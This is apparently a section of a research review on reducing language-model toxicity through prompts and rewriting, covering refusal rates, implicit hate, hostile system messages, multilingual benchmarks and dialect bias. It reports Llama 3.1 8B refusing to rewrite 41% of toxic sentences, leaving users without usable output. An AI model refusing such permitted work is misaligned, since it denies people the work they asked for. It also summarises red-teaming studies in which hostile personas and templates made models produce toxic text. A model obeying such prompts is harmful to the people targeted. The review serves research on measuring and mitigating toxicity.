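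Unrelated exemplars could still help with models that often refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused less often when Yu and colleagues gave it five example pairs, and perhaps any series of completed rewrites would have that effect. Testing this would take one model, the 671 ParaDetox sentences and three prompts: the plain request, the request after seven unrelated exemplars, and the request after seven detoxification pairs. Human raters would have to judge whether the rewrites keep the original meaning, because the automatic scores are higher for whichever prompt leads to the smallest edits.

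### Lost meaning, blandness and additions

The worst rewrites change what the writer meant. In one APPDIA comment, the writer wishes to spit unvaccinated saliva on somebody and their family. Two of the GPT-3.5 prompts turned this into "I wish you and your family well", and the other two turned it into a hope that the family would stay safe from the saliva. The human reference drops the target but keeps the hostility, with a wish to "weaponize" the saliva. When hostility is the message, a rewrite can hardly be harmless and still keep the meaning.

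Blandness is a milder form of the same fault. GPT-3.5 replaced an attack on Marxists as brainless and hypocritical with a mention of people "with differing political beliefs". This removed the charge of hypocrisy, an opinion the writer was entitled to hold. The rewrite still received a joint score of 0.49.

Models also add material. When GPT-3.5 was given a vulgar remark that "west" is spoiled, meaning the geographical West, its zero-shot rewrite described a privileged person who may act entitled. Řehulka and Šuppa found that Llama 3 sometimes added a note about its rewrite or a label such as "Translation:", mainly when the prompt contained no examples. They removed these additions with a program. Claims invented within the sentence are harder to recognise.

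### Refusals

Instruction-tuned models learn to avoid offensive material, and some refuse to rewrite a toxic sentence even when asked to remove the toxicity. When prompted without examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 278 of the 671 ParaDetox sentences (41%). With five examples, it refused 213 (32%).

Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure, so the low scores reflect both refusals and poor rewrites. Without examples, the model answered 393 sentences, and about 391 of the answers were non-toxic. Over the answered sentences alone, the joint score works out at roughly 0.51 without examples and 0.55 with five. About two thirds of the improvement in the overall score with examples came from fewer refusals, and the rest came from better rewrites. At this quality, even a model that never refused would have scored well below the human references, because its rewrites strayed too far from the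 originals.

Refusal rates differ a great deal between models. Yu and colleagues report no refusals for Qwen 2.5 7B, which got the same prompt, and Pesaranghader and colleagues mention none for GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old, and a current model could behave quite differently. Refusals are a bigger problem in rewriting than in continuation, because a polite refusal to continue an offensive opening counts as a non-toxic output, while a refusal to rewrite leaves the user without a usable sentence. The most offensive comments, which most need a rewrite, are presumably also the most likely to be refused.

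### Rewriting a model's own output

After a model has written an answer freely, a developer can use a style prompt to ask that model, or another one, for a less toxic version. This takes only one extra pass, unlike repeated revision in a dialogue, but it roughly doubles generation time because the rewriter has to read the whole draft and write a text of similar length. The rewriter also cannot start until the draft is complete, so the user no longer sees the answer appear word by word. The exemplars in the augmented prompt add more text to read for each request, and a system like MetaDetox writes fifteen rewrites for one input.

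Errors made in one stage carry over into the next. The rewriter receives only the draft, so it cannot restore what the draft left out, and it can damage a draft that needed no change. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 drafts are toxic, and a rewriter repairs 95% of toxic drafts but distorts the meaning of 10% of clean ones. If it rewrites everything, 2 drafts remain toxic and 96 clean ones are distorted. A developer could instead rewrite only what a classifier flags. If the classifier catches 90% of the toxic drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, about 6 toxic drafts remain, but only one clean draft is distorted. This approach also requires only 46 rewrites instead of 1,000. However, it inherits every bias of the classifier, including false alarms about dialect.

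At its zero-shot refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B would also refuse to rewrite about 15 of the 36 toxic drafts that the classifier caught. For each refusal, the developer would have to withhold the answer or ask for a new one, because using the original draft would publish the toxic text.

There is little evidence on how well such a pipeline works with a plain prompt. In Leong and colleagues' test, even a specialised rewriter did little to reduce the toxicity of GPT2-large's continuations. A modern instruction-tuned model would probably do better, but scores on ParaDetox cannot confirm this because its toxic sentences were written by people, not language models.

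### Rewriting training text

Developers can also rewrite the data before training, so that a model never learns from the toxic version. The amount of computation then depends on the size of the data, since rewriting a billion words means generating about a billion words. In the training data for GPT-2, 4.3% of the documents are toxic. At that rate, rewriting only the toxic documents would mean generating about 43 million words, assuming they are of average length.

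A model trained on rewritten text can learn the mistakes in it. DetoxLLM, a detoxification model with 7 billion parameters, learned both to remove toxicity and to discard meaning from training pairs in which ChatGPT had written the neutral version. Yu and colleagues observe that ChatGPT tends to recast whole sentences. On a sample of the DetoxLLM data, the reference rewrites had a similarity of only 0.45 to the originals, and DetoxLLM's rewrites reached 0.49. On ParaDetox, DetoxLLM removed toxicity from 95% of the sentences, but its similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for human writers.

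Strict selection can prevent part of this. Moskovskiy and colleagues gave nine open models ten detoxification examples each and had them rewrite toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The researchers removed refusals with a classifier, then ranked the candidates for each sentence by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity to the input. This ranking puts copies and remaining refusals at the bottom, because a copy is still toxic and a refusal does not resemble the input. The final set has 16,000 pairs.

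They fine-tuned mT0 on this set and compared it with prompted models on the 2024 joint score:

| System | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |
| mT0, trained on the selected rewrites | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5, ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Gemma 2, ten examples | 0.353 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten examples | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.357 |

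The trained mT0 model outscored the prompted models, including several whose rewrites it had learned from. This is partly because it was trained on only the best of several attempts at each sentence. Its advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers selected the training pairs with two of the measures in the final score, and ChrF favours small edits. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave some independent support. It preferred this model's outputs in 59% of comparisons with an mT0 trained on human-written pairs, and the other model's in 19%.

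The selected rewrites still contained some toxic words. The number of words from a list of toxic terms fell from 4,467 to 14 in the Russian texts, but only from 323 to 102 in the German ones. The German list has just 247 entries, so it misses much of the toxic language in the originals and gives only a rough idea of how much remains.

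## Tests in difficult conditions: implicit toxicity, hostile context, other languages and dialects

Most tests of toxicity reduction use English text in which the harm comes from offensive words, with prompts that don't otherwise encourage toxicity. Asking for "less toxic" text is harder to do effectively when a sentence is hateful without being rude, when the rest of the prompt encourages abuse, or when the text is in another language or a minority dialect. Most studies of these conditions either don't include such a request or use methods that act inside the model, so they provide only indirect evidence about style prompting.

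### Harm without offensive words

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a claim that the members of some group have "been bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and little else. The claim is hateful but contains no offensive word. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or swear words. Each prompt was a list of example sentences about one group, either neutral or subtly hostile, and GPT-3 added a similar one. For 62 hostile lists, human annotators judged about two thirds of the new sentences to be toxic. A base model can therefore reproduce the attitude of example sentences that contain no offensive words.

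On the part of ToxiGen that people had checked, two widely used toxicity classifiers did little better than chance, each with an AUROC of 0.57. This test was unusually hard because the researchers had generated some of the statements to mislead classifiers. But the same two classifiers also scored only 0.47 to 0.65 on three collections of subtle hate speech written by people. Training them on ToxiGen raised their ToxiGen scores to 0.96 and 0.93.

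A style prompt could fail on such text for a similar reason. The invented sentence "My neighbour never shuts the gate, but people from over there are raised that way" contains no insult to delete. To make it less toxic, the model has to identify the generalisation, not the complaint, as the problem and remove a claim the writer made. An instruction to replace only offensive words, like the one Pesaranghader and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, would leave the sentence unchanged. A scorer that reacts mainly to words would probably rate the sentence as harmless, so the unchanged copy would count as a success.

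The toxicity score can also improve while the harm remains. If the original had contained "that idiot" instead of "my neighbour", removing the insult would make the score much lower but leave the stereotype in place. The similarity score used in detoxification tests would be higher for this rewrite than for one that removed the stereotype.

Word-based methods leave more implicit toxicity behind. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a classifier trained on ToxiGen to score continuations by Pythia-1B, a small base model, on RealToxicityPrompts. A word filter lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.548 to 0.450, the smallest reduction of the five methods compared, none of which was a prompt. The study's own method, which changes the model's training, lowered it to 0.245.

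Surana and colleagues tested DExperts on statement openings from ToxiGen, and 98.5% of GPT-2's outputs scored below 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 100% on RealToxicityPrompts. The small drop is hard to interpret. The ToxiGen outputs could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, and the study relied on Perspective API, which misses some implicit hate, so the true share of harmless outputs may be well below 98.5%.

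Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, came closer to style prompting when they had Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model, paraphrase statements from ToxiGen and a second collection of implicit hate into matched toxic and non-toxic versions. They used the pairs to develop and test a method that shifts the output of selected attention heads. The method reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it with. Vicuna's paraphrases were the test material, so the result is little evidence of how well Vicuna rewrites. If its "non-toxic" versions kept some of the stereotypes, the benchmark would count those stereotypes as acceptable.

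### Answers that are toxic only in context

Some answers are toxic only as a reply to a particular question. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of the answer "Yes, this is common sense" to a question about whether disabled people are a burden on the world. They call this context-level toxicity, and they call toxicity that is visible in the text itself utterance-level.

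Their method extends Leong and colleagues' toxification reversal. The model first writes several continuations of the input and judges which kinds of toxicity each contains. The worst example of each kind then serves as a hostile prefix, and the least toxic continuation as a friendly one. The method combines the differences between the hostile prefixes and the friendly one, then reverses the result.

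Yi and colleagues tested this on 526 questions, using hostile templates that people designed to get around safety training. The table below gives the toxicity probability of the answers alone and the share of question-answer pairs that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled toxic. The two columns use different scorers and measures, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Model | Method | Answers alone (%) | Question-answer pairs (%) |
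|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | None | 71.2 | 58.4 |
| | Self-debiasing | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| | Toxification reversal | 43.3 | 53.8 |
| | Yi and colleagues | 31.0 | 52.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, tuned | None | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| | Self-debiasing | 30.8 | 28.8 |
| | Toxification reversal | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| | Yi and colleagues | 4.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, tuned | None | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| | Self-debiasing | 24.9 | 29.8 |
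| | Toxification reversal | 20.2 | 32.4 |
| | Yi and colleagues | 10.0 | 28.8 |

On the base model, the new method more than halved the toxicity of the answers alone but reduced the share of toxic pairs by only about a tenth. On Llama-2-7B-chat, every method lowered the measured toxicity of the answers alone but slightly increased the share of toxic pairs. Yi and colleagues suspect that style as well as meaning affects Llama Guard's ratings, which could explain the increase. On Vicuna, self-debiasing left the fewest toxic pairs, but perplexity rose from 12 to 175, so many of those answers may have been barely readable.

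The models also had trouble recognising context-level toxicity, and a model that doesn't recognise the harm in an exchange is unlikely to remove it on request. When Llama-2-7B-chat judged its own answers, it agreed with automatic scores of the answers alone 80% of the time, but with Llama Guard's verdict on the whole exchange only 37%. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. These accuracies need some caution, because the correlations between the judgements and the scores were low throughout (0.10 to 0.47), and a model can be accurate on rare toxicity by almost always answering "no".

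Yi and colleagues did not test a plain request. The style prompting template contains only the text to rewrite, so a model given "Yes, this is common sense" has no reason to change anything. Adding the question would reveal the problem, but the developer would still need a new answer rather than a rewrite, because the only harmless answer is some form of "no", which reverses the meaning a rewrite is supposed to keep.

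### Hostile context

A request for less toxic text is only one part of the prompt a model conditions on, and it may achieve little when the rest is hostile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's output is toxic 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and that a polite request halves the odds, which lowers the rate to about 5%. Now suppose that a hostile system message (the developer's standing instructions to a model) multiplies the odds by 60. Without the request, 87% of the outputs are toxic. If the request still halves the odds, the rate is 77%, so most outputs are toxic even with the request.

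In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system message to assign 90 personas to the version of GPT-3.5 that ChatGPT ran on at the time. For each persona, the model continued 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled evenly across the range of toxicity. In a separate test, it commented on groups, countries, professions and other subjects, mostly when asked to say something negative. The comment scores in the table are averages of the highest toxicity score in five attempts.

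| Persona | Continuations | Comments | Share of hostile requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.09 | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.11 | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.42 | 0.62 | 96% |

The "good person" persona, the closest this study comes to a request for less toxic text, did not change the toxicity of the continuations. Their average toxicity was already low without a persona, so there was little room for improvement. In the comments, where the request itself was hostile, the good persona nearly halved the toxicity score. Negative personas had much larger effects. Ouyang and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they asked InstructGPT for offensive text.

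*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a neutral system message with a hostile one that encouraged rude output. It used two sets of about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of each opening. The figures are the shares of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Context | Challenging openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, base | No system message | 100% | 31% |
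| GPT-3.5 | Neutral | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Neutral | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

The neutral message contained no instruction about toxicity, so the improvement over GPT-3 comes from training. The hostile message undid almost all of that improvement. On non-toxic openings, it made both tuned models far more toxic than the untuned GPT-3. Over a wider set of 33 hostile system messages, GPT-4 was more toxic on average than GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 followed the instructions more precisely. If so, the ability to follow instructions that makes a style prompt effective also makes a model easier to prompt into producing toxic text.

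A more obviously toxic opening did not always produce more toxic text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new openings that scored higher for toxicity than those in the challenging subset. With the neutral message, GPT-4 produced a toxic continuation for 17% to 19% of these openings, compared with 31% for the original ones. The researchers suspect this is because GPT-4 refused more often.

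Later studies suggest that hostile context is still a problem, at least for smaller models. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) asked models to write tweets in languages spoken in Singapore and gave them demonstrations of the task. GPT-4o-mini and SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, resisted the demonstrations better than most, yet 42.8% of GPT-4o-mini's Tamil tweets and 19.0% of SEA-Lion's were hateful. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes automated tests, published in 2025, in which models became much more vulnerable over the course of long conversations.

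*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that methods for reducing toxicity are now broadly accessible to developers. It used Perspective API to measure the average toxicity of models' responses to attempts to bypass their safety training. However, a model can comply with a harmful request in polite language and still get a low toxicity score.

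These studies did not add a request for less toxic text to the hostile material, so they do not measure how much such a request would help. The closest test is the repeated-revision experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which one immoral instruction had more effect than several polite ones. A developer can avoid part of the problem by sending only the finished draft to a separate rewriter. The rewriter then does not receive the hostile persona, but it also lacks the earlier conversation, which it would need to recognise an answer like "Yes, this is common sense" as harmful.

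### How strongly the output depends on the prompt

A method that acts only through the prompt depends on the model attending to the right part of it. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) studied how detoxification changes a model's reliance on its prompt. They detoxified instruction-tuned versions of RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, each in two ways: by fine-tuning on replies that argue against hate speech, and by reinforcement learning in which a hate speech classifier rewarded harmless outputs.

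On 5,549 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of RedPajama's completions that were toxic fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. For Falcon, it fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with either method.

The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much each prompt token influenced each new token. If $a_i$ is the influence of prompt token $i$, scaled so that the values add up to one, the spread of influence is the entropy

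$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the influence. For a prompt of four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if all four have equal influence, and 0.59 if one has 85% of the influence and the other three have 5% each.

In the original models, entropy was low for the first few generated tokens and then rose steeply, so a few prompt tokens strongly influenced the start of the output. Fine-tuning spread this influence more evenly over the prompt. Reinforcement learning reduced toxicity nearly as much as fine-tuning but left the pattern almost unchanged.

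This suggests that the start of the rewrite is critical for a style prompt. The request can work well if the model relies mostly on the words "less toxic", but it may have little effect if the model relies mostly on the insult in the original sentence. That would fit the weak results on GPT-2 and the large improvement from blanking out words in the opening. But the reinforcement learning result shows that a model can become less toxic without changing how much it relies on each token, so relying heavily on a few tokens isn't harmful in itself.

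Scalena and colleagues tested trained models but not a detoxifying instruction, and entropy does not show which tokens have the most influence. A direct test would compare the influence of "less toxic" with that of the insult and check whether rewrites fail more often when the insult has more influence. It could also show whether the seven exemplars in the augmented prompt increase or reduce the request's influence.

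### Other languages

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 425,000 openings, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. Most come from ordinary web documents, but toxic text was scarce in nine of the languages, so the researchers translated about 70,000 openings to fill the gap. The openings average about 400 tokens, compared with about a dozen in RealToxicityPrompts, so they give a model much more toxic context to continue.

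PolygloToxicityPrompts tested 62 models in 17 languages, using 5,000 openings per language and ten continuations of each. GPT-3.5's average toxicity was 0.197 in the languages with the most available text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in the group with the least. For the multilingual model Aya 101, it rose from 0.179 in the first group to 0.212 in the last. All 17 languages have fairly large amounts of text online, so the gap may be wider for languages outside the benchmark.

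Part of the gap may come from the scorer. *Aya Model* (2024) translated the same harmless English openings into other languages, and Perspective API consistently rated more of them as toxic in some languages than in others. Translation can also add or remove toxicity. A difference of 0.02 between groups of languages is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves worse in one group.

RTP-LX, another benchmark, covers 28 languages with about 1,000 openings in each. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), professionals translated some from RealToxicityPrompts, and people wrote others to elicit culture-specific toxicity. Native speakers labelled harms including insults and subtle slights, which makes the benchmark more useful for testing implicit toxicity than a list of swear words.

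*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) used both benchmarks to test an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On RTP-LX, the model failed on 2.3% of the English openings and 3.9% of the German ones, and it did worse in languages with less training text. Further safety training in English alone reduced the average failure rate to 1.6% in languages with more training text and 1.0% in those with less, a better result than training on a balanced mix of languages. The 2024 study also found that the benefits of preference tuning carried over between languages. These results are encouraging for safety training, but a model that has learned to refuse in more languages could be worse at rewriting text in all of them.

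Jain and colleagues added no instruction beyond each model's standard format, so their results show how models behave by default, not how well they respond to a request. The TextDetox competition is more informative about requests. In 2025, both baselines had lower judge scores when averaged over nine languages than in English alone, and the drop was about twice as large for zero-shot GPT-4 as for fine-tuned mT0. A plain request therefore seems to lose more effectiveness outside English than task-specific training does.

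That comparison varies the language of the text and does not isolate the effect of the request's language. A user with a toxic Hindi comment could write "less toxic" in English or in Hindi. The model may have seen the English phrase more often in training, but the Hindi phrase keeps the whole prompt in one language, which may make an English rewrite less likely. Dan and colleagues mention a recent defence that relies on English for safety while requiring output in the user's language, which suggests an English request can be a sensible choice. A proper test would run both requests on the same comments and have native speakers rate the results.

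### Minority dialects and mentions of minority groups

Reducing toxicity can make a model worse for people who were not being toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, the decoding-time method GeDi, and filtering ten outputs to keep the least toxic. None of the methods used a prompt, and all four depended on comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

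Xu and colleagues measured how well detoxified models predicted harmless tweets. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English (English typical of white users) and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The untreated model's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, and this ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi.

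Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality fell more for African American English, especially in staying on topic. When judging topicality, workers preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often for African American English as for white-aligned English. The exact ratio is uncertain with 50 tweets per dialect, but the difference was in the same direction for every method.

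Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments, which have the bias against African American English that Sap and colleagues found. Many toxic comments are also about minority groups, so a classifier learns to associate the groups' names with toxicity. A method that steers a model away from toxicity then also steers it away from the dialect and the names.

They predict that prompts "will likely exhibit the same type of biases", but they did not test this. The work they cite on prompts concerns specially constructed triggers, mostly found by automatic search, rather than plain requests. A style prompt uses no labelled comments, so any bias would have to come from the model's training. It could come from web text in which people treat the dialect as rude or, in an instruction-tuned model, from raters who preferred standard English. The respectful request made InstructGPT more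 biased by one measure, which suggests that a well-meant instruction can have such side effects, although that test did not involve dialect.

The wording of the style prompt may add to the risk, because it instructs the model to write a "less toxic" version even when the input is harmless. If a harmless sentence is in African American English, the dialect may be the most obvious thing to change. In a rewriting test, this bias replaces the user's own words rather than affecting only the model's continuation.

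A researcher could test this with Xu and colleagues' matched tweets. They would pass harmless tweets in both dialects through the style prompt and the augmented prompt, and count how often the rewrite changes the dialect or removes a mention of a group. The test would also need the "paraphrased" control and raters who know the dialect well.
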